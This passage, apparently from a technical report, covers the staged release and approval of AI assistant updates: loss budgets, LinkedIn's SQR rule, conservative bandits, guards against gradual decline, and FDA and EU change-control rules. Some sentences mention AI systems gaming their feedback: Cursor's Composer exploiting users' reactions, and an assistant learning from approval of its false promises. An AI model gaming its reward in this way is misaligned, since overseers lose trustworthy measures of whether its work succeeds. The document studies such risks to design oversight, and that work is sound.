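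A reasonable trial for the customer-service firm would let the agent choose between holding and releasing to 10%, the two actions with the most data. Any wider release would need a person's approval. The firm would record the agent's probabilities and any changes people make to its choices. After a year it would have 52 more rounds, enough to improve its estimates for those two actions but not to settle whether the agent should release to everyone.

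## Choosing how many users to expose at each stage

The customer-service firm can decide how much it is willing to lose on a release, then calculate how many users it can expose without a serious risk of losing more. A fixed first stage of 10% would expose 10,000 of its users to every new version. That may be far too many for an update that changes how the assistant handles refunds, and needlessly few for one that corrects its spelling.

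### A budget for losses

Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward*, the published version of *Balancing Risk and Reward*, turn this idea into an algorithm. At each stage t, the firm gives the new version to m users chosen at random, while the other users in that stage keep the old one. The cost of the stage is the effect on the exposed users:

rₜ = sum over exposed users of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

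Y(1) is a user's outcome with the new version, and Y(0) is what it would have been with the old one. A negative total is a loss. The firm sets a budget B, also negative, and a tolerance δ. If R is the total over all the stages, the requirement is

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Within this limit, the algorithm exposes as many users as possible, up to half of each stage's users, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. The variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the exposed share. This expression is about 101 when q is 1%, 11 when it is 10% and 4 when it is 50%.

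The algorithm gives each stage its own tolerance Δₜ and requires

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) ≤ δ

A release finishes within budget if it gets through every stage within budget, and each stage has a probability of at least 1 − Δₜ of doing so if the earlier ones did. With δ = 5% and four equal stages, each stage gets a tolerance of Δₜ = 1 − 0.95^(1/4) = 1.27%. If the firm doesn't know how many stages it will need, Li and colleagues suggest tolerances that shrink with the square of the stage number. For δ = 5%, these start at 3.1%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and they keep the overall chance of exceeding the budget to at most 5% for any number of stages.

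### A worked example

Suppose the outcome is the number of problems the assistant solves for a user during a stage, with a standard deviation of 1 between users. Based on past updates, the firm expects an average effect of 0 per user, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It will accept a loss of 100 solved problems. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose it knows the average outcome with the old version exactly and measures losses against that average.

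If m users get the new version, the total effect has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.05²m² + m. The first part reflects uncertainty about the version, which affects all the users in the same direction. The second comes from chance differences between users, which partly cancel out. A normal distribution has 1.27% of its probability more than 2.23 standard deviations below the mean, so the largest permitted m satisfies

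2.23 × √(0.0025m² + m) = 100

The solution is about 718 users, or 0.7% of the firm's customers.

The results then update the firm's estimate. Its variance falls from 0.0025 to v = 1/(400 + 718), and its mean μ becomes the total observed effect divided by 1,118. If L is the loss still allowed, the next stage must satisfy

L + μm ≥ 2.23 × √(vm² + m)

Squaring both sides at the limit gives a quadratic equation, with q = −2.23 now standing for the normal quantile:

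(q²v − μ²)m² + (q² − 2Lμ)m − L² = 0

The algorithm solves this equation and checks the answer against the original inequality, since squaring can introduce a false solution.

| Average effect in stage one | Loss still allowed | Users in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 28 | 90 |
| −0.05 | 64 | 390 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,040 |
| +0.05 | 136 | 2,900 |
| +0.10 | 172 | 50,000 (the maximum) |

Even with no sign of improvement, exposure rises to 1,040 because the firm is less uncertain about the version. Exposure jumps in the last row because the estimated gain per user, 0.064, almost offsets 2.23 standard deviations of uncertainty about it, 0.067, so adding users hardly increases the risk.

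The full algorithm also accounts for the uncertainty about what each exposed user's outcome would have been with the old version, which lowers the first stage to about 580 users. If the estimate stays at 0, the second stage allows only about 555, because the firm still can't be sure how much the first 580 users lost.

The 5% tolerance is also an average over all the versions the firm considered plausible beforehand. If this version's true effect is −0.10, there is a 15% chance that exposing 718 users will lose more than 100 in the first stage alone. A firm that is too optimistic about its updates will therefore exceed its budget more than 5% of the time.

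### What the simulations found

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. Larger budgets and tolerances generally led to faster releases. They also simulated a version that started out harmful and improved at every stage, as it might if engineers were repairing it. This release never reached half of the users when the budget was too small. Saving some of the budget for later stages helped the release expand faster once the version became beneficial.

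In another test, they set a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%, and ran each kind of release 5,000 times.

| Outcomes | Releases that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.22% |
| Each user's two possible outcomes correlated | 1.52% |
| Only two possible values | 1.30% |
| Heavy tails | 1.24% |
| Effect worsens at every stage | 18.28% |

The first four results are well within the tolerance. The paper describes the average effect in these tests as +1, but its formulas for two of the distributions give −1. A harmful version seems more likely, since a beneficial one would almost never lose 500.

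Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with a form of Thompson sampling, a bandit method that favours each option according to the probability that it is the best. If p is the probability that the new version is better, this form exposes a share of users equal to

pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

where c is a setting that the firm must choose. When p is 10%, the formula exposes 10% of users if c = 1 and 25% if c = 0.5. In the simulations, small values of c exposed too many users at the start and large ones expanded too slowly. The method also overspent the budget, but nothing in its formula includes a budget. The comparison shows that a good method for finding the better version may not limit losses. It doesn't show that this algorithm would beat another method designed to do so.

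The researchers also simulated individual users from the stage-by-stage averages of a six-stage release at LinkedIn. When they gave the algorithm a budget of 1,500 and held back most of it for the last two stages, its schedule roughly matched LinkedIn's. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a specific budget, so a firm might use this method to work out how much risk it implicitly accepted in past releases. Li and colleagues don't report using the algorithm to run a live release.

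### Late, shared and rare harms

The algorithm assumes that exposing one user doesn't affect another. This assumption fails if the new assistant sends more people to human staff, because customers with the old version then wait longer too. The difference between the groups therefore understates the harm.

The algorithm also needs each stage's outcomes before it chooses the size of the next. Suppose the first 718 users solve 108 fewer problems, which exhausts the budget, but only a third of that loss has been recorded by the end of the week. The average effect per user then appears to be −0.05, so the algorithm exposes another 390 users.

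A worsening effect causes a similar error, because past stages make the next one look safer than it is. In the simulation where 18.28% of releases exceeded the budget, the effect fell by 1 per user at every stage. Reserving some of the budget would help, but the firm would have to guess how fast the effect might worsen.

Rare, severe harms are more dangerous because a normal distribution fitted to the first few hundred users may not reflect them at all. Suppose a version solves an extra 0.1 problems per user but destroys the records of one user in 5,000, which the firm equates to losing 1,000 solved problems. Its average effect is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 problems per user. There is an 87% chance that none of the first 718 users loses their records. If none does and the average effect among them is +0.10, the algorithm exposes 50,000 users next. About ten of those users lose their records, for a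 net loss of 5,000 solved problems, or 50 times the budget.

The true standard deviation of outcomes in this example is about 14, but the estimate from the first 718 users is 1. The heavy-tailed simulation doesn't test this problem, because both versions had equally heavy tails. Li and colleagues give an alternative calculation that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It requires a margin of 8.8 standard deviations instead of 2.23, which would reduce the first stage in the simplified example to about 102 users. But it still depends on the estimated mean and variance, so it can't account for a harm that isn't reflected in either.

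Limiting each stage to ten times the size of the last would give the firm more time to notice destroyed records. With 7,180 users in the second stage, the firm would have a 76% chance of seeing at least one destroyed record before it exposed 50,000 users. But even one would exceed the budget, so the firm would still need a backup of the records.

### LinkedIn's earlier rule

LinkedIn had already tried to replace guesswork with a calculation. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that the company's staff ran more than 5,000 experiments a year and used over 300 different sequences of exposure levels in 2015. An average release had four stages of about six days each.

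Xu and colleagues argue that waiting at a low exposure isn't always cautious. In their example, a version lowers revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% exposure would be too short to detect the loss and would cost 14 × 0.1 × 1% = 1.4% of a day's revenue. Two days at 50% would be enough to detect it and would cost 1%.

Their framework, SQR (for speed, quality and risk), defines risk as

|relative effect| × share of traffic affected × share of users exposed

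The last two factors have minimum values, so that a terrible version counts as risky even if it reaches very few people. If a change affects 10% of traffic and moves a measure by 4%, its risk is 0.1% at 25% exposure and 0.2% at 50%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the firm can go no further than 25%.

A daily statistical test determines whether to widen the release, stop it or wait for more data. LinkedIn set the test to allow up to a 20% chance of widening a version that was too risky, and up to a 1% chance of stopping one that was acceptable. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends widening. The company accepted these settings because it could identify bad experiments quickly by other means. Complaints to the customer-service firm can take weeks to arrive, so it should keep the release at its current size by default instead.

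Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments and found that the method would have expanded 71% of them to half of users and stopped the rest. Those that reached half would have taken a median of 12 days, about half the actual time. The replay doesn't show how many of the stopped releases were harmful, because the formula treats a large improvement as just as risky as a large loss. They also describe a system that carries out the recommendations automatically once engineers approve the plan, and they advise keeping a release at 50% of users for at least a week before releasing it fully.

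SQR assesses the risk of each stage separately, so a version whose losses stay just below the tolerance could keep losing stage after stage. The algorithm of Li and colleagues would instead subtract those losses from a budget shared across stages.

### Staying close to the old version

Conservative bandits set a limit relative to what the firm would have earned by changing nothing. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that after every round t,

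total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average reward of the default option and α is the share of that reward the firm is willing to lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first lets an ordinary bandit algorithm propose an option. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the total reward if it takes that option. If the estimate meets the limit, it goes ahead, and otherwise it uses the default.

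For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the default earns 0.5 and α is 10%. Each round with the default earns 0.05 more than the limit requires. An untried option might earn 0, which is 0.45 less than the limit requires. The algorithm must therefore use the default nine times before it can try something new, which takes a weekly release agent more than two months. But if no outcome is worse than a reward of 0, exposing only 10% of users to the new option loses at most 10% of the reward, so the firm could start immediately. That reasoning fails for harms like destroyed records, which are much worse than an unsolved problem.

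Wu and colleagues prove that the limit adds regret roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the extra regret. In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. The extra regret hardly grows with time. In their simulations with α = 10%, the method eventually performed almost as well as an unrestricted bandit.

Using the default for a long time can build up a dangerously large allowance for losses. After 100 weeks in the example, the agent could earn nothing for 11 weeks in a row without breaking the limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead applies the limit to each round separately, so earlier rewards can't offset a large loss later. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) also limits each round, for several agents that share a baseline, but it applies the limit to their average reward,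 so one group of customers could still do badly. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits losses in the reward the agent actually receives instead of its expected reward.

The customer-service firm could use a conservative bandit to choose among several assistants over a long period. If the firm is gradually releasing a single version, a fixed budget is easier to explain and doesn't grow just because the previous year went well.

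### A learned policy inside the limit

Conservative UCB also suggests a safe way to use a release agent. The agent proposes a number of users, and separate software that the agent can't change lowers the number if needed to stay within the loss budget. The agent can still learn when to expose fewer users than the budget allows. This protects the firm even if the agent's reward is wrong, as long as the software measures losses independently of that reward.

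*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method to agents whose actions affect later situations and notes that the right limit is harder to define for them. If a release leaves engineers with a month of repairs, a fair comparison must include what the old version would have earned in that month.

The software can apply other limits at the same time and use the lowest. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a planning tool that finds the largest share of traffic a firm can still move back within a set time. If the customer-service firm can return 20,000 users an hour to the old version and wants to finish within two hours, it should never expose more than 40,000. *Counterfactual Invariant Envelopes for Financial UX* (2026) proposes a limit that shrinks as abuse increases:

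exposure ≤ maximum × e^(−κA) × min(1, remaining budget / planned budget)

Here A is the abuse rate and κ controls how strongly the limit responds to it. With κ = 50, an abuse rate of 2% reduces the limit to 37% of the maximum.

The firm should log these reductions as it logs managers' overrides, recording both the agent's proposal and the final number.

### When to stop and go back

The firm should write its rules before the release starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. They might look like this:

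| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Withdraw immediately | Staff confirm one case of a harm on an agreed list, such as destroyed records |
| Withdraw | Estimated losses reach the budget, or the version is worse than the old one with a probability above 95% |
| Hold | Outcomes are missing, or late losses have not had time to arrive |
| Widen | A full week has passed, late losses are on record, and every limit allows more users |
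| Ask a person to decide | Four weeks have passed without a decision |

Separate stages make these rules easier to apply. According to Spotify's *phased rollout* page, a continuous increase can keep going without anyone deciding that it should. The company uses staged releases as standard and varies the stages with the risk, so a small wording change might go from 5% to 50% to 100% of users within three days. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends stricter release rules for agents with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read information.

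The firm should test its thresholds on past releases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats the length of the comparison and the size of the loss that triggers a withdrawal as settings to test, because conditions can change during the comparison. Running the two versions at the same time keeps the firm from blaming the new one for a bad week that affected both. According to the paper, the change in conditions may also have corrupted the new version, if the firm trained it on the affected data.

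Withdrawing a version may not undo what it did. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts each update through four states: a frozen candidate, a candidate that has passed its audit, a limited live trial, and a permanent version. If the trial fails, the system restores the previous version, but this doesn't reverse emails or payments the agent has already sent. The paper therefore calls for separate procedures to compensate for such actions, and recommends recording them along with the reason for the withdrawal. For robots and other systems with AI components, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) adds that engineers must recheck the state of the system's policies after restoring an earlier version. The customer-service firm has a similar problem if the old assistant can't read records the new one created, so it should rehearse a withdrawal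 before the first stage.

Engineers may also want to repair a version partway through its release. Li and colleagues allow this and suggest saving some of the budget for it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* treats each changed version as a new candidate unless the firm has separately justified its method for learning during the trial. The second approach is safer for anything beyond a trivial repair, because good results from the earlier code may not apply to the new code. The firm can restart its estimate from the original assumptions but keep subtracting past losses from the same budget, so that a team can't get a fresh allowance of 100 by changing one line.

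## Approving a long series of updates

A loss budget limits the harm from one release, but the customer-service firm also has to limit the combined harm from many. A year of small, tolerable losses can leave it with a much worse assistant than it started with.

### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Suppose the firm measures the share of problems its assistant solves and the share of its answers that contain no errors. Few updates improve both, so the firm approves any update that improves at least one measure and lowers neither by more than 0.05. Now suppose every update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

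| Updates so far | Problems solved | Answers without errors | Passes against its predecessor | Passes against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.900 | | |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.9125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5875 | 0.8875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.900 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.775 | Yes | No |

After 20 updates, both measures are down by 0.125. This is bio-creep, a gradual decline through updates that each look acceptable compared with the one before. The name comes from drug trials, where this can happen if researchers compare each new drug with the latest one that proved "not much worse" than its predecessor.

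Nobody made a mistake in this example, but real tests also let some bad updates through by chance. If a test wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable updates and the firm tests 20 such updates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The error rate can be much higher when a team uses the same data to choose an update and to judge it. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. In five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates gave no gain or a loss on data set aside from the start. Among updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update on two thirds of the data, judges it on the remaining third, rotates the parts, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds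 a minimum. This reduced false improvements to 1.7% or less. The average gain per accepted update also rose, partly because the method rejects small gains, so the rise doesn't show that a firm would end up with a better model.

If the firm tracked only one measure, it could prevent bio-creep by requiring every update to show a proven gain. Requiring a proven gain on each of two measures would block an update that greatly improves one and leaves the other unchanged. No test can prove that a change is exactly zero, so the firm has to allow a small margin of possible loss and limit how much those losses can add up over many updates.

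### Comparing with every earlier version

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem for diagnostic software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which manufacturers could not change without another review. The FDA had just proposed letting manufacturers deploy changes under a procedure agreed in advance, but had not specified the procedure. The researchers assumed that a manufacturer might propose any change, including a harmful one, and started with four simple approval policies.

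| Policy | What a new version must do |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, since the policy approves every version |
| Reset | Pass a test against the current version |
| Baseline | Pass a test against the original version |
| Fixed | No new version can pass |

Reset allows the decline in the first table. Baseline would stop that decline at the second update, but it doesn't protect later improvements. If the assistant's solution rate had risen from 0.60 to 0.75, Baseline could approve a version with a rate of only 0.56, as long as the other measure was still above its original level.

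Feng and colleagues instead require each new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. If the tests make no errors, neither measure can fall more than 0.05 below the highest level any approved version has reached, however many updates follow.

The policy makes these comparisons in order, starting with the oldest version, and stops at the first failure. This order keeps the error rate down without further correction, because the policy approves a bad version only if that version passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level of a single test.

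### A budget for mistakes

Feng and colleagues also limit the number of bad approvals. Their first policy, called BAC for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number within a moving window of rounds below a limit α:

sum of the error levels of all tests in the window ≤ α

Each test uses part of this budget, and its share becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The simulations used an α of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds, which gives an error level of about 1.3% per round if the policy divides the budget evenly.

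A lower error level requires more data. Suppose two versions of the assistant each solve about 60% of problems, and the firm wants an 80% chance of showing that the new one isn't more than 5 points worse. It needs about 1,200 conversations with each version at an error level of 5%, and about 1,800 at 1.3%. The firm's 20,000 conversations a week are enough for that, but comparing a new version with ten old ones would take all of them. Diagnostic software doesn't have this problem, because a manufacturer can run every old version on the same patients' records. A customer's reaction depends on which assistant replied, so the firm would have to keep old assistants in service. It could instead compare each update with only the original version, the current one and the best so far, and accept slightly weaker protection.

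With an infinite window, the policy would never recover any of its budget and would eventually have too little left to approve anything. The policy could instead limit bad approvals as a share of all approvals, but a manufacturer could then lower that share by submitting trivial updates. For example, one bad approval in five is 20%. If the manufacturer then switches back and forth 15 times between two nearly identical versions, the share falls to one in 20, or 5%, without any improvement to the product. Feng and colleagues note that some companies have made trivial changes to their products to make comparison harder for competitors, to extend patents, or to sell something as new.

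Their second policy, BABR, therefore divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and worse on none. Three new benchmarks in the window raise the total available for testing from 0.2 to as much as 0.8, so a manufacturer that makes real improvements can get later ones approved sooner.

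### Results for good and bad updates

Feng and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on simulated diagnostic software, with a margin of 0.05. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The table gives the average sensitivity over the whole run, with the final version's sensitivity in brackets.

| Policy | Updates get gradually worse | Updates get better and worse in turn | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
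|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 0.762 (0.711) | 0.922 (0.958) | 0.790 (0.803) |
| Reset | 0.761 (0.715) | 0.791 (0.801) | 0.840 (0.956) | 0.771 (0.802) |
| Baseline | 0.781 (0.779) | 0.766 (0.749) | 0.845 (0.958) | 0.779 (0.803) |
| Fixed | 0.788 (0.788) | 0.697 (0.697) | 0.574 (0.574) | 0.682 (0.682) |
| BAC | 0.784 (0.778) | 0.787 (0.799) | 0.825 (0.952) | 0.753 (0.801) |
| BABR | 0.784 (0.777) | 0.787 (0.799) | 0.825 (0.954) | 0.757 (0.802) |

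The first column uses the pattern of alternating losses from the example above. Reset approved about nine such updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity, while BAC and BABR approved about one and lost 1 point. In the second column, Baseline approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions it had already approved.

Error control delays the gains from good updates. When the updates were good, BAC ended up within a point of Blind, but its average improvement over the original across the whole run was between 66% and 72% of Blind's. BABR did slightly better than BAC only when improvements were large, because small ones seldom produced a new benchmark. Reset did as well as either policy in three of the four settings, so a firm that trusted its engineers never to propose a series of slightly worse versions would have little reason to use anything stricter.

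These results assume that conditions stay the same. Feng and colleagues also tested updates that were worse than the current version on average but temporarily looked better as conditions changed. BAC approved some of them, and the final version's sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 if the manufacturer had changed nothing. BAC still worked when every version got better or worse together and their ranking stayed the same. Even under stable conditions, Feng and colleagues don't think an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

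### Cheaper tests

Two recent papers make it easier to control errors over a long series. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the fact that two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. If two versions of a program that sorts customers' requests agree on 98% of them, their error rates can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, so a firm with a tolerance of 3 points can approve the update without checking any answers. If the disagreement rate exceeds the tolerance, people need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed data, 56% of harmless updates needed no checking, and the others needed a median of 327 checked answers instead of 2,906. The theory doesn't cover open-ended replies, so the firm could use it for the sorting program but not for the assistant.

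Balachandran also spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates. This limits wrong verdicts, but performance can still decline over a series of correct ones. If the firm compared each sorting program only with its predecessor, 20 updates that each lost 2 points would all be within the tolerance, but together they would lose 40 points.

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) control errors for AI systems that analyse data and make decisions. One of their examples, an agent similar to a release agent, decides from an experiment's results whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app, while another AI model keeps proposing changes to its decision rule. Before deploying a changed agent, the researchers test it on new simulated experiments in which the feature has no benefit. Like Li and colleagues' tolerances for release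 stages, the permitted chance of a wrong approval shrinks with each update, from about 0.3% for the first to 0.003% for the tenth, and the total never exceeds 0.5%.

Testing at such small error levels would soon require too many real patients or customers. It is practical with simulated data because the number of datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the update number. The tests kept the false-launch rate at or below 4.4%, within the 5% target, whereas it reached 18.3% without them. The agent also kept 96% of the ability to detect useful features that the best valid updates would have given it. In a second example, on comparing drug products, it kept 82%. Each method had only 20 runs of ten updates, so the experiments don't test a long series. The guarantee also covers only the conditions the researchers simulated. A firm can easily simulate an experiment in which a feature does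 nothing, but its simulations of customers' reactions to a new assistant would be much less reliable.

### Learning which approval rule to use

Feng and colleagues' policies protect against bad updates as long as conditions are stable. When conditions change, a strict rule may keep an outdated version in use, while a lenient one may approve a version that works only briefly. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes learning the approval strategy from experience. Its method, learning-to-approve (L2A), runs several strategies side by side and gives more influence to those with lower losses.

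L2A can also abstain, which means making no prediction and accepting a fixed penalty δ. A hospital could abstain by referring the patient to a specialist, and the customer-service firm by passing the customer to a human. Abstaining differs from keeping the old version, which can also get worse as conditions change.

Three settings define each candidate strategy: how readily it approves new versions, how much weight it gives to predicted performance, and how quickly it reacts to new results. One strategy always abstains. Others approve everything, test each version repeatedly, or use MarkovHedge, an existing method designed for conditions that may change in the worst possible way. No strategy may use a version if a cautious estimate of its recent loss exceeds δ by more than a small margin.

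After each round, L2A multiplies the weight of every strategy by

e^(−λ × loss in that round)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The learning rate λ controls how strongly it reacts. Suppose three strategies start with equal weights and λ is 1.6, about the average in Feng's simulations.

| Strategy | Loss per round | Weight after 10 rounds | Weight after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
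| Always abstain | 0.10 | 39% | 17% |
| Repeated testing | 0.08 | 53% | 83% |
| Approve everything | 0.20 | 8% | Almost 0 |

L2A then combines the strategies' decisions according to their weights. It abstains in some cases and otherwise averages the predictions of the approved versions. The firm can't average two replies from a chat assistant, but it could randomly assign customers to versions in the same proportions.

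Because one strategy always abstains, L2A can include risky strategies and still limit the average loss. Feng proves a bound that, without the terms for estimation error, is

average loss ≤ L / (1 − e^(−λL)) × (λδ + ln(m) / T)

Here m is the number of strategies, T is the number of rounds, and L is the most that any permitted version can lose on average in one round. A version must first have a recent loss of no more than δ plus the small margin. If conditions can't raise its loss by more than V from one round to the next, then L is δ plus the margin plus V. (Feng's full condition also compares each round with averages over several earlier ones.)

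If conditions can change without limit, L is 1, the highest possible loss. With δ = 0.15, ten strategies and 50 rounds, the lowest possible bound is then 0.30. If V is 0.30 and the margin is negligible, L is 0.45 and the bound falls to 0.24. After ten rounds it would be 0.40, far above the cost of abstaining. As the number of rounds grows, the bound can approach 0.15. The bound applies to an average over time, so results could still be bad in a particular month.

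### Four simulations and two real datasets

Feng tested two forms of L2A, one with four strategies and one with 12. Each simulation had 50 rounds of 75 labelled observations, and the penalty for abstaining equalled the original model's loss.

| Conditions | Proposed updates | Result for L2A |
|---|---|---|
| Change whenever repeated testing approves a new version | Retrained on the last four rounds | Abstained more over time |
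| Change slightly every four rounds | Retrained on between one and five past rounds | Abstained at a steady rate |
| Stay the same | Retrained on all past data | Abstained less over time |
| Stay the same | Usually retrained on the last two rounds, so most updates are harmful | Abstained less over time |

None of the four fixed strategies did well in every simulation. Repeated testing was good in stable conditions and poor in the first simulation, where each approval triggered a change. MarkovHedge had the opposite pattern. L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of the four in every simulation. It did much better than all of them when conditions changed slightly but often, because one of its additional strategies suited those conditions and none of the four did.

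L2A had less of an advantage in the tests on real data. The first test used records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. A simulated developer retrained a model every quarter to predict which patients would die in hospital. The original model's loss rose slowly from 0.08 to 0.10, which was also the loss for abstaining. Approving every update had the lowest average loss, 0.075. L2A and repeated testing both averaged about 0.08, and L2A gradually moved towards approving everything. To protect patients' privacy, the database shifts dates at random within a year, which may have hidden some of the changes in conditions.

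The other dataset contained Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018. The task was to predict a review's rating, from one to five stars, using its text. A simulated developer proposed a new model every month, and Feng used 2,000 reviews a month to judge the models. The original model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing worked best, and L2A did almost as well.

In both cases, a simple fixed strategy would have done at least as well as L2A, but it was a different strategy each time. L2A's advantage is that a team doesn't have to know in advance which strategy to use. Two datasets, both with fairly gradual changes, are not enough to show how often that advantage matters.

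### What learning-to-approve requires

The method needs true outcomes for a representative sample after every round. Intensive-care records eventually show who died, but customers' complaints can take weeks to arrive. Until they do, a harmful version can appear to have a lower loss than abstaining, and L2A will shift weight towards strategies that approve it.

The bound covers only the loss that the firm records. If the firm records a proxy, such as clicks on "yes, solved", the bound guarantees nothing about how many problems were solved. The same is true of BAC and BABR.

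The bound on average loss also requires a known limit on how far conditions can shift. Past data can suggest a value, but a new product or a change in the law may cause a larger shift than any in the log. Feng assumes a single measure of loss, so the average could hide harm to a small group of customers.

The harm from each abstention must also stay fixed. This may be a reasonable assumption when the system abstains on a few difficult cases, but not when it abstains often. If the assistant passed half of its 20,000 weekly conversations to the firm's staff, they would receive over 1,400 a day on average but could handle only 1,000. Queues would grow, and each further abstention would do more harm than the last.

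### Rules for planned changes

Regulators now allow some updates without a new review if the manufacturer planned them in advance. In the US, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market an AI-enabled medical device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency's website still listed as final in February 2026. National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 version.

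In the three parts of a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The 2024 version of the FDA's guidance says that its recommendations aren't binding and that manufacturers may use another approach that complies with the law.

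According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change outside the plan needs a new submission, and manufacturers should assess the effects of planned changes both individually and together. The combined assessment matters for bio-creep because each change could pass its own test while the device gets worse. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the FDA's December 2024 text recommended including only a "limited number" of modifications in a plan. Feng and colleagues' policies, by contrast, are meant to stay safe whatever the manufacturer proposes.

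The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical and recruitment software. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. According to Recital 128, this covers changes to both the algorithm and its performance. A new intended purpose still requires another assessment.

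Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. An assistant that learns from customers' approval of its false promises would be in such a loop, although ordinary customer service probably isn't a high-risk use. An approval test that compares versions on data from such a loop could miss the bias, because every version would look good on the same distorted feedback.

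These provisions are law, but most providers don't have to comply with them yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments effective from 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Choosing between a fixed and a learned rule

A fixed approval rule is the better choice for the customer-service firm. If the firm needs two weeks to test and approve each assistant, 50 rounds of learning would take almost two years. Many complaints would arrive too late for the next decision, and the firm's staff couldn't take over if the system abstained in many cases. A fixed rule is also easier to explain to a regulator or manager, because they can work out in advance which results would lead to approval. The rule would compare each update with the original,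 current and best assistants, and count every test against one error budget.

A learned rule makes more sense for a company that updates often and sees true outcomes quickly. At one update every five hours, Cursor would complete 50 rounds in less than 11 days. Its feedback arrives within an hour but consists of users' reactions, which Composer has already learned to exploit. Cursor would need a faster measure of whether code works before it could safely let an algorithm learn how readily to approve new versions.

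A company could also combine the two by letting L2A choose only among versions that have passed the fixed comparisons. Feng's bound holds however the developer selects the candidates, so this screening doesn't weaken it. The comparisons would protect against bio-creep while conditions are stable, and abstention would be the fallback when conditions change. If L2A began to abstain often, the company should have people review the recent approvals, since the change in conditions might also have made the fixed comparisons unreliable.

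## Evaluating an agent that keeps learning while conditions change

### The policy and the learning rule

An approval test covers one version of a system. If the customer-service firm replaces its assistant every two weeks, it also needs to evaluate the procedure that produces new versions. Behdin and colleagues distinguish an agent's policy from its learning rule, which determines how experience changes that policy. Two assistants could give identical replies today and still differ greatly in a year if one learns from quick clicks and the other from problems that stay solved.

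A small example shows how much the learning rule can matter. Suppose a release agent keeps an estimate Q of an action's weekly reward and moves it towards each new reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If α is 1/n in week n, Q is the plain average of all the rewards so far, while a fixed α of 0.15 gives recent weeks more weight. If the action earns about 10 a week for 100 weeks and then only 4 a week, the plain average is still 9.5 ten weeks after the change, but the estimate with the fixed α has fallen to 5.2.

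The fixed α makes the estimate less accurate in stable conditions, because the estimate keeps reacting to noise. Its standard error is 0.28 times the standard deviation of a weekly reward, compared with 0.10 times for an average over 100 weeks. A test during a stable period would therefore favour the average, even though it can hardly adapt when conditions change.

### Four ways for conditions to change

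Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of non-stationarity after deployment. Each affects the evaluation differently.

| Source of change | Example for the customer-service firm | What the evaluation needs |
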